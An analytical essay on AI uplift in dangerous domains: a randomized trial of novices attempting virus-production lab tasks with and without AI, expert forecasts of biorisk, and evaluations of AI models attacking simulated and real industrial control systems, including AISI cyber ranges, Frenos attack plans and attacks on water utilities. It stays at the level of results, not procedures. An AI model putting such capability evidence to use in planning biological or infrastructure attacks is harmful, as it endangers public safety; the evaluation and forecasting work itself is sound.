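*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices at the bench. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

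The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no instruction beyond safety training. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

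The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The trial's main question, which the organisers had registered in advance, was whether AI helped people finish all three core tasks.

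It did not appear to. Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site also published the success rates for the individual tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
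| RNA measurement (final) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, though it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. These results suggest that AI may have helped, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one comparison could easily look significant by chance.

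Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry over to later steps.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the results.

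### What so few successes can rule out

A one-sided test of whether AI helped gave a P value of 0.759 for the main result, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time. This doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

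The trial's results rule out very high success rates under its own conditions. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to finish. If the true rate with AI had been 15%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have occurred less than once in a hundred trials. Many experts had expected more successes, and this result is hard to reconcile with their view of what novices could do with mid-2025 models.

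The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing in either group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. Even from a low base, a doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying to do something harmful.

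The trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one workflow, and the organisers had made the cloning task easier than real cloning often is. Even the nine people who finished may have been unable to do a whole project by themselves.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which provides little statistical evidence. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried over three days to get bacteria to make a particular protein. Five used the internet alone, and five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person finished without AI and three finished with it. After two attempts, three had finished without AI and four with it, but chemical analysis confirmed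 the protein for only two people without AI and three with it. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so some who finished might have failed without that help.

### Why bench results lag behind test scores

Tacit knowledge is the most obvious explanation. Someone growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy, and a video may teach this better than text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the course of the trial, people in the AI group came to expect less from the models, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

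However, tacit knowledge doesn't explain the results for the individual tasks very well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. AI also seemed to help most with this task. It gave no advantage in finishing the cloning task, much of which consists of planning on a computer. If tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, AI should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

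Wrong advice explains the cloning result better. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. In an early version of the study at Los Alamos, a model with vision and voice often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, though users complained that its answers were too long.

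This part of the gap will probably shrink as models improve. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, and GPT-5.6 later scored 60.0%. The test is only a written one, but it covers knowledge close to what the models in the cloning task lacked.

Participants may also have used the models poorly, since Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored well below the models they were using. The bench trial provides little direct support for this explanation, because neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture. But that comparison is weak, since people may ask for more help when things are going badly, which would hide any benefit. METR adds in its essay on the trial that users could take months to learn how to use a model most effectively, and that other developers could take months to build useful tools around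 it. If so, a trial held soon after a model's release would underestimate what people can eventually do with it.

Most participants failed at cloning and virus production, and the AI group was ahead at most intermediate steps when the trial ended. More people in either group might have finished with another month, but the data don't show which group would have gained more from it.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

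Researchers were debating whether the need for tacit knowledge keeps people from misusing biology before these trials took place. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, made an influential case that it does. In her account, even programmes with money and trained scientists struggled because practical skill stays with particular people and teams and is hard to transfer. Poor management and secrecy made transferring it harder. On this view, better written advice helps only a little, since the programmes that struggled already had plenty of documents.

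In 2025, two RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that assessments of AI wrongly assume that weapons work depends on skills nobody can put into words. They pointed to people without formal training who had carried out complex technical projects, and to written accounts detailed enough to convey laboratory work. They also judged that models available in 2024 could describe the important steps accurately. An earlier RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI, but it used older models and tested only planning.

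Zhang and colleagues cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the importance of the barrier and argue that AI may now be lowering it. All their evidence comes from computer-based tasks, and they call the effect at the bench an urgent open question.

The Active Site trial partly supports both views. The cell culture result supports Brent and McKelvey, since most novices used ordinary online material to learn a skill that supposedly needed a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, even though they worked in a well-equipped laboratory with the materials provided and no need for secrecy. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view better, although bad designs caused some of the failures and a better model might have prevented them. Much of her argument is also about organisations, which the trial could not test because participants worked alone.

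The evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but "laboratory skill" is not a single barrier, because it includes some abilities that novices pick up easily and others that they don't. Forecasters would do better to consider each skill separately. So far, the trials provide evidence on only a few skills, and they used models that are now more than a year old.

### Trained biologists

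Trained biologists already have most of the manual skill that novices lack, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. OpenAI's outside testers at SecureBio similarly thought that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including bench scientists with little computing experience, despite the model's weaknesses in judgement and communication.

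Developers have tested whether AI helps trained biologists write plans. In an OpenAI trial published in 2024, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of 50 PhD-level biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of 50 students by 0.25 points. Neither result was statistically significant. Later models helped more. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists averaged 64% of the available marks with the model, compared with 37% without it. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

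These trials suggest that experts now gain more from AI than they did in 2024, though the tasks and scoring changed along with the models. As with the other written tests, a good plan may still fail at the bench. There seems to be no published controlled trial of whether AI helps trained biologists with physical laboratory work. AI has helped improve protocols when laboratory staff ran its suggestions and reported the results, but this work had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift.

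Such trials would be harder to run than the one with novices because, according to METR's essay, teams of experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new. No one has published a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to running more trials. METR recommends a new trial about every six months and identifies the shortage of people who can run one as the main constraint. Money is probably a lesser obstacle. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

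## Did forecasters foresee AI's progress in laboratory biology?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting surveys, has twice asked experts and superforecasters about AI in laboratory biology. A central question from each survey now has an answer. AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test years earlier than respondents expected, but it helped novices with laboratory work far less than they expected.

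### The written test

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some capability, including one in which it matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, months after the survey.

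When people expect an event to be more than five years away and it happens within months, they have probably misjudged more than the speed of progress. Many of the forecasters may not have known how well existing models already did on virology questions. Superforecasters made much the same mistake as the experts. The institute had invited them for their results in geopolitical tournaments, and doing well in those would not have taught them much about how models were scoring in virology.

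The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. But most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and a forecast of 2035 can't be shown to be too early until 2035. Scoring the survey in 2026 can therefore reveal only forecasts that were too late, even if the respondents expected some of the other capabilities too soon.

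### The bench trial

In August 2025, Active Site told the institute about its ongoing trial with novices because it wanted forecasts of the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of novices would finish all three core tasks with the internet alone, and what share would finish with both the internet and AI. The table gives the median forecasts and the rates the trial's researchers had assumed when they chose its size.

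| | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

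The forecast for the internet group may have been close to the true rate. If that rate was 12%, there was still about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 people would finish. The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high, since even the superforecasters' 16% is hard to reconcile with the trial's result.

It is less clear that respondents overestimated AI's relative effect, since every forecast ratio in the table falls within the trial's wide 95% interval. Some of the error for the AI group came from overestimating novices in general. Multiplying the actual internet rate of 6.6% by the median respondents' ratio of 2.25 gives a forecast of about 15% with AI. By this calculation, 12 points of the 22-point error came from overestimating novices and 10 from overestimating AI. But if AI adds a fixed number of percentage points, the corrected forecast is about 22%, and most of the error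 came from overestimating AI.

### Superforecasters and virologists

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists were furthest off, by 23 percentage points for the internet group and 35 for the AI group. But virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. Applying each group's expected increase to the actual internet rate gives a rate with AI of about 9% for the virologists and 13% for the superforecasters, so the virologists would have been closer to the actual AI rate if they had predicted the internet rate correctly. The virologists' ratio is also nearly equal to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks by pooling data from the whole trial, although that estimate's 95% interval (0.69 to 2.35) also includes the superforecasters' ratio.

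Which group did best therefore depends on whether forecasts are judged on how many novices would succeed or on how much AI would change that number. The ratios are only a rough guide to what people believed, because each compares a group's median forecasts for the two arms, and those medians may have come from different people.

According to METR (2026), novices' baseline ability was a major point of disagreement before the trial. Virologists may have overestimated it because they no longer notice much of what they do at the bench, as Collins found with the scientists he studied. That would be a problem for forecasts in any closed domain, since forecasters must get most of their information from people who already have the skill.

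The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else and got P values of 0.065 for the AI forecast and 0.179 for the internet forecast. Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave 0.239 and 0.727. None is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The tests also compare averages, which a few extreme answers can shift, whereas the published forecasts are medians.

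Parry and colleagues therefore also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the actual respondents and recalculates the medians. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The researchers call this ordering robust, but the usual standard is closer to 95%. The survey's other questions give the superforecasters some more support. Of the 15 respondents who were most accurate across 12 questions with known answers, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

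### Estimates of outbreak risk

Respondents in each survey estimated how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least about 100,000 people. The trial survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and it included accidents as well as deliberate releases. The median estimate was 0.3% both among the experts in the test survey and among all respondents in the trial survey. Individual estimates varied widely. In the trial survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

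Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters. A modest change seems reasonable, since the trial tested novices working alone with mid-2025 models, and an outbreak could also start with a trained scientist or a laboratory accident. Respondents made considerably larger cuts to their estimates of whether novices could make a virus.

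They also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate was 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it was 1.3%. A tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, went with roughly a fourfold rise in estimated risk. The answers were closer together than in the original survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved towards the group.

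Experts in the test survey gave a similar median estimate, 1.25%, for a similar scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, a harder task than those in the trial. Their median fell to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

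The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the written test, which is higher than the median estimate if half of non-experts could make influenza. Such estimates are noisy, so the two medians may not really differ, but experts seem to have found a high test score about as alarming as widespread practical ability. By the time of the trial survey, o3 had reached that score, yet the median estimate of risk was still 0.3%. The respondents and the exact question were different, so this is not direct evidence that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that people may attach more risk to a milestone when it is distant than after a model has reached it, and that conditional forecasts like these are a poor guide to how people will later judge the risk.

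### Forecasts for later trials

Respondents also predicted the results of future trials with the same design and size but newer models. After they learned the 2025 result, their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. No repeat of the trial has been published, so these forecasts can't be checked yet.

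A repeat of the study at the same size would test these forecasts only roughly. In a group of 77, a 7% success rate means five or six people. If that were the true rate, between two and ten people would succeed about 96% of the time. Eleven successes (14%) would be good evidence that the 2026 forecast was too low, but seven or eight would fit both the 2026 and 2030 forecasts.

There are already some signs that the forecasts are too low. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). For the cloning task, the trial's original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt.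 Twelve people completed the task, so success at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope better with badly written prompts.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the cloning task. Sixty people in the group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had planned the task correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it. If completion of all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have reached about 11%, the forecast for 2030. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at lab work, and more success at cloning would not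 necessarily lead to more success at producing the virus. Still, it is a reason to doubt that success rates will take until 2030 to double.

The UK AI Security Institute has also reported more practical help from AI than the trial found. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but this does not show how many would have succeeded without it. The institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. That is a large improvement in planning, where the models in the Active Site trial often gave bad advice.

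### Do people underrate scores and overrate effects?

The two surveys could mean that people underestimate how quickly AI's test scores rise and overestimate how much practical difference higher scores make. If this were a general tendency, forecasters could correct for it by predicting earlier dates for test scores and lowering their estimates of uplift.

Other forecasts only partly support the idea. The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were mostly too low on benchmarks, but they were also far too low on AI companies' revenue, which is a practical outcome.

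Forecasters may also have overestimated AI's help only with hands-on laboratory work. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI made novices about 3.5 times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Applying the trial survey's median ratio of 2.25 to Zhang's study would have underestimated the effect.

The two surveys also covered different periods. The test survey asked when future models would reach a threshold, while the trial survey asked mainly about models that people could already use. The trial survey's error is therefore weak evidence about whether people overrate AI's future progress. The error may also not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science generally, so respondents might have been just as wrong about a trial of a new textbook.

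Another explanation is that forecasters, who knew the models did well on written tests, had not seen them choose the wrong materials for a beginner who could not recognize the mistake. On this view, the forecasters misjudged a weakness of mid-2025 models, and the same forecast might be accurate for a model without that weakness.

A better test would ask the same people to predict both a written score and a laboratory result for the same models and skill. Repeating the Active Site trial would at least show whether the overestimate persists. If far more than 7% of novices succeed with 2026 models, many of the forecasters who overestimated AI in 2025 will have underestimated it a year later.

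## How well do forecasts hold for industrial control systems?

Some of the survey questions about laboratory biology now have answers, but there seems to be no dated public forecast to check for industrial control systems. Several tests from 2025 and 2026, along with a growing number of reports about real attacks, give some idea of how far off a forecaster would have been by reasoning from better-documented fields.

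### What public text leaves out

Public text lacks details of individual sites as well as manufacturers' private programming dialects and manuals. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and one site may combine controllers of several makes and ages that different contractors installed. Each site also has its own settings. A control program might open a valve when a reading passes 40, but only the plant's own drawings, not the manufacturers' manuals, show which valve it is and whether 40 means degrees or litres per second.

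Much of this information exists in writing. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, says that engineering firms, equipment vendors and the contractors who connect systems often hold detailed documentation and have inside knowledge of several industrial sites. Attackers increasingly target these firms, so the information is less secure than its absence from the public internet suggests. It may also reach AI developers through conversations with their models. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports the view of the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are putting their technical problems to public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge building up there. A model would learn from those conversations only if its developer trained on them, which depends on the contract and the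 user's settings.

Plant engineers also have less room for the kind of trial and error that fills programming forums, because a mistake may break a pump or cut off a town's water. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) notes that even testing or upgrading an industrial system can disrupt essential services. Attackers can also damage the equipment they are working on. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one controller to a related model. The work took hours and left the controller unusable. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes the same experiment as a sign that AI lowers the barrier to such attacks, though significant hurdles remain without human guidance.

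An attacker who wants to change a process without the operators noticing has to avoid breaking the controller, but one who only wants to stop the plant may not mind breaking it. Industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack may disrupt them. Missing knowledge is therefore a bigger obstacle to precise control than to disruption, and a forecast of "attacks on industrial systems" is hard to interpret unless it separates the two.

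According to Alspach (2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*), the need for specialist knowledge kept many attackers away from industrial systems for years. Models have seen little of this knowledge, but they won't necessarily be slow to become dangerous here, because an attacker often needs other skills first.

Companies usually connect their plants to office computers, which use production data for tasks such as billing and planning, but keep the controllers on a separate inner network. An intruder who enters through a staff member's account therefore starts on the office network and has to work inwards. Office networks run mostly on common, well-documented software, so models have plenty of relevant training data.

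Some controllers lack even this separation. Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that more and more industrial devices can be reached directly from the internet, despite repeated hacking campaigns against them. An attacker who can reach a controller that way has little need for skill at breaking into office networks.

### AISI's simulated plant

One of AISI's cyber ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on this range and on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Fully breaking into the company network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts,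 but that it could not complete Cooling Tower.

AISI warned against taking this as evidence that models lacked industrial knowledge, because the model had got stuck in the parts of Cooling Tower that consist of ordinary IT systems. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested soon afterwards, also got stuck on the IT steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither failure revealed much about how the models would have handled the controllers.

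In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A forecast that models would fail until developers trained them on data from real plants would have been wrong within weeks.

The chance of completing such a range is roughly a product:

P(whole range) = P(getting through the office part) × P(completing the control part once there)

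In April, the first factor was so low that the test provided no information about the second. In May, the product was about 30%. A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them, so the newer checkpoint must have completed the control part in at least about 30% of the runs that reached it. This figure is very approximate, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true overall rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

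The newer checkpoint probably succeeded because it was better at the office part. It also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The overall count does not show how often it reached the controllers and then failed, so better industrial skills could also have contributed.

Skills from an open domain can limit a model's score on a test named after a closed one. While they do, the score will rise about as fast as those skills improve, and AISI's estimates of the doubling time for cyberattack tasks had already fallen to a few months. Later, the missing industrial knowledge may become the limit. Suppose a model completes the control part half the time once it gets there. As its chance of getting through the office part rises from 10% to 100%, its overall score rises from 5% to 50% and then stops. Scoring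 the two parts separately would keep forecasters from expecting slow progress because the early scores are low, or a perfect score too soon because the scores then rise steeply.

AISI's ranges are also easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is actively defending it, and the usual defensive software is missing. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The lack of a penalty probably matters more for a plant than for an office, because plant operators watch the physical process and may notice a change in pressure or temperature even if the security software misses the intruder. But AISI's token limit probably reduced Mythos Preview's performance.

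No later model seems to have a published score on Cooling Tower. The two GPT-6 models that solved AISI's most difficult range had to get past stronger security controls than those in The Last Ones, and AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at that range. The GPT-6 models' success suggests that a better-protected office network would no longer delay the strongest models for long, but it does not show what they could do with unfamiliar industrial equipment once past that network.

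### The Frenos study of attack plans

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a much larger test of industrial knowledge in ten models. Sabin reports that it included nearly 17,000 individual tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about possible targets, and the model had to work out the steps to reach the objective. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, and the others did far worse.

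The right-hand column of the table is a rough calculation, not a result from the study. It assumes that a plan has ten steps, that a model gets each one right with the same probability, and that a single mistake ruins the plan.

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded | Steps right, if a plan has ten |
|---|---|---|
| The three most successful | about 90% | 99% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% | 90% |
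| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% | 84% to 89% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% | 74% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between 36% and 90%. Under the table's assumptions, even the model that succeeded 5.2% of the time got about three-quarters of the steps right. A model may therefore know a good deal even if it scores near zero on complete plans, and a forecaster who saw only that score could underestimate how soon it would rise.

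These results are hard to turn into a dated forecast because Frenos did not name the models. Nobody outside the company can match the scores to release dates or to the models' general ability, which most forecasting methods need. General ability also may not reliably predict success here, since three models that Frenos placed at the frontier succeeded less often than a foreign open-weight model. Differences in how readily the models refuse such requests might explain some of this gap.

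The study tested only planning. In biology, good written answers poorly predicted what novices could do in the lab. The gap between written answers and practical performance may be smaller in industrial control, because an agent can carry out much of its plan over a network without manual skill. But a plan can depend on a wrong guess about how a plant is set up, and a written test won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

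Frenos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look urgent. But the study's design could have made the models look weaker than they are. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, told reporters that the researchers' set-up was fairly simple and that one with more context and feedback might have given the models an advantage.

### Tests with real equipment

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could see which attacks their security measures missed. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the work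 was at least about 27 times as fast.

That figure is much better evidence of what a model can do for experts than of what it could do for anyone else. The researchers knew the plant well and had built a set of tools for Claude in advance. They also estimated the time saving rather than measuring it against people who did the same work without AI. But when one of the prepared tools failed during a run, Claude recognised the failure and found another known method that worked. Sonnet 4 was also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

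Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, gave newer models far less help. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a mock factory in a laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The firm told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance about industrial systems. The models met all eight of the firm's objectives, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone. A person had to approve any action with a physical effect.

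These results are the best public evidence that a model can work with industrial control systems without the non-public documents that make the field a closed domain. The models inferred the purpose of much of the equipment from what they observed on the network, and they often found another approach when one failed. Security measures slowed them down or flagged unusual activity, and some equipment at first rejected their commands. According to Pogorelec, the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but one run combined work that would previously have taken several specialists days.

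It is less clear how far this would carry over to a real plant. A model might need several tries at each objective, so meeting all eight doesn't establish how often it would succeed. A laboratory that has to buy its equipment will probably have fewer obsolete or modified devices than a factory that has run for 40 years. Moving an arm is also simpler than keeping a chemical process in a chosen state while operators and safety systems respond. None of the published tests seems to have measured that kind of control, where missing process knowledge should matter most.

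### AI in real attacks

On 19 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at a widely used family of industrial controllers. The agencies called this an evolution in what attackers can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). They thought the attackers were mainly gathering information and refining their methods for later disruption. They also considered controllers reachable from the internet to be at high risk, so some attackers may not need to go through an office network.

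The warning came during a series of attacks on water systems. More than 30 community systems in Minnesota were attacked in a single week. The worst effect that Lawfare's *Iran's Perfectly Calibrated Cyberattack* describes, however, was in one city, where officials asked residents to use less water for a few hours. By October, Pogorelec counted disruptions at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states, some of which had lost pressure or flooded. Attackers had also stopped a British power plant for four days, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply.

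AI isn't responsible for all of this. Lawfare's account of the Minnesota attack doesn't attribute any of it to AI, and Help Net Security reports that a group with suspected links to Iran had been reaching industrial controllers since at least March by a method that didn't require a software flaw. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that suspected Iranian hackers had long studied American infrastructure and the controllers it uses. They might have done much the same without an AI model.

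Investigators have published more about AI's role in an attack on a Mexican water utility, part of a campaign against several government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The industrial security company Dragos later reconstructed how the attackers had used AI, mostly Claude. Jay Deen of Dragos said the AI had "identified OT infrastructure" (industrial equipment) and begun to suggest ways into it without being given any specialist context (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). But Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control systems, and the AI had not devised a new kind of attack.

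This fits the Booz Allen results quite well up to the edge of the control system, but not beyond it. One possible reason is that the attackers were using models from months earlier. The utility's defences may also have been better than the laboratory's, or the attackers may have lost interest.

The experts Sabin interviewed in August similarly said that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need, without fundamentally changing how they break in. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to get hold of a device or work through its technical manuals before they could target it. If a model now spares them that work, it is giving them knowledge that public text was supposed to lack. The model may have learned it from manuals available online, in which case some industrial equipment was better documented than it seemed.

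Incident reports can't show how large this uplift is, because they include no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Investigators may also miss AI's role when it leaves no distinctive trace. On the other hand, AI cases could be overrepresented, since security companies have reason to publicize the ones they find. A rise in reports could therefore mean that attackers are using AI more often, or only that investigators have started looking for it.

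### What forecasters have said

The published statements about AI and industrial systems are mostly warnings without dates, so they can't be proven wrong by any particular year. Frenos expects freely available models to make attacks on these systems easier in time, and Kaspersky predicts that attackers will eventually benefit as knowledge builds up in public models. Professional forecasters did give dates for Google DeepMind's cyberattack tests in 2024, but those tests covered computer security in general.

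The closest thing to an official baseline is the cybersecurity section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the report judged that AI could help with many parts of an attack but could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps alone. It mentioned agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, or failed to recover from simple errors. This judgement was about existing models, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast, but it soon became unsafe to rely on for planning. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in April, though not reliably and only against an undefended network. By October, the models in Booz Allen's laboratory were recovering from complex errors.

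A forecaster could have done better in early 2026 by assuming that attacks on industrial systems would become feasible soon after attacks on office networks. Mythos Preview completed an attack on AISI's simulated plant within weeks of first completing one on its simulated company network. That assumption would have been wrong, or at least unproven, for attacks that require precise control of a process. One simulated plant is also very little evidence for a general rule.

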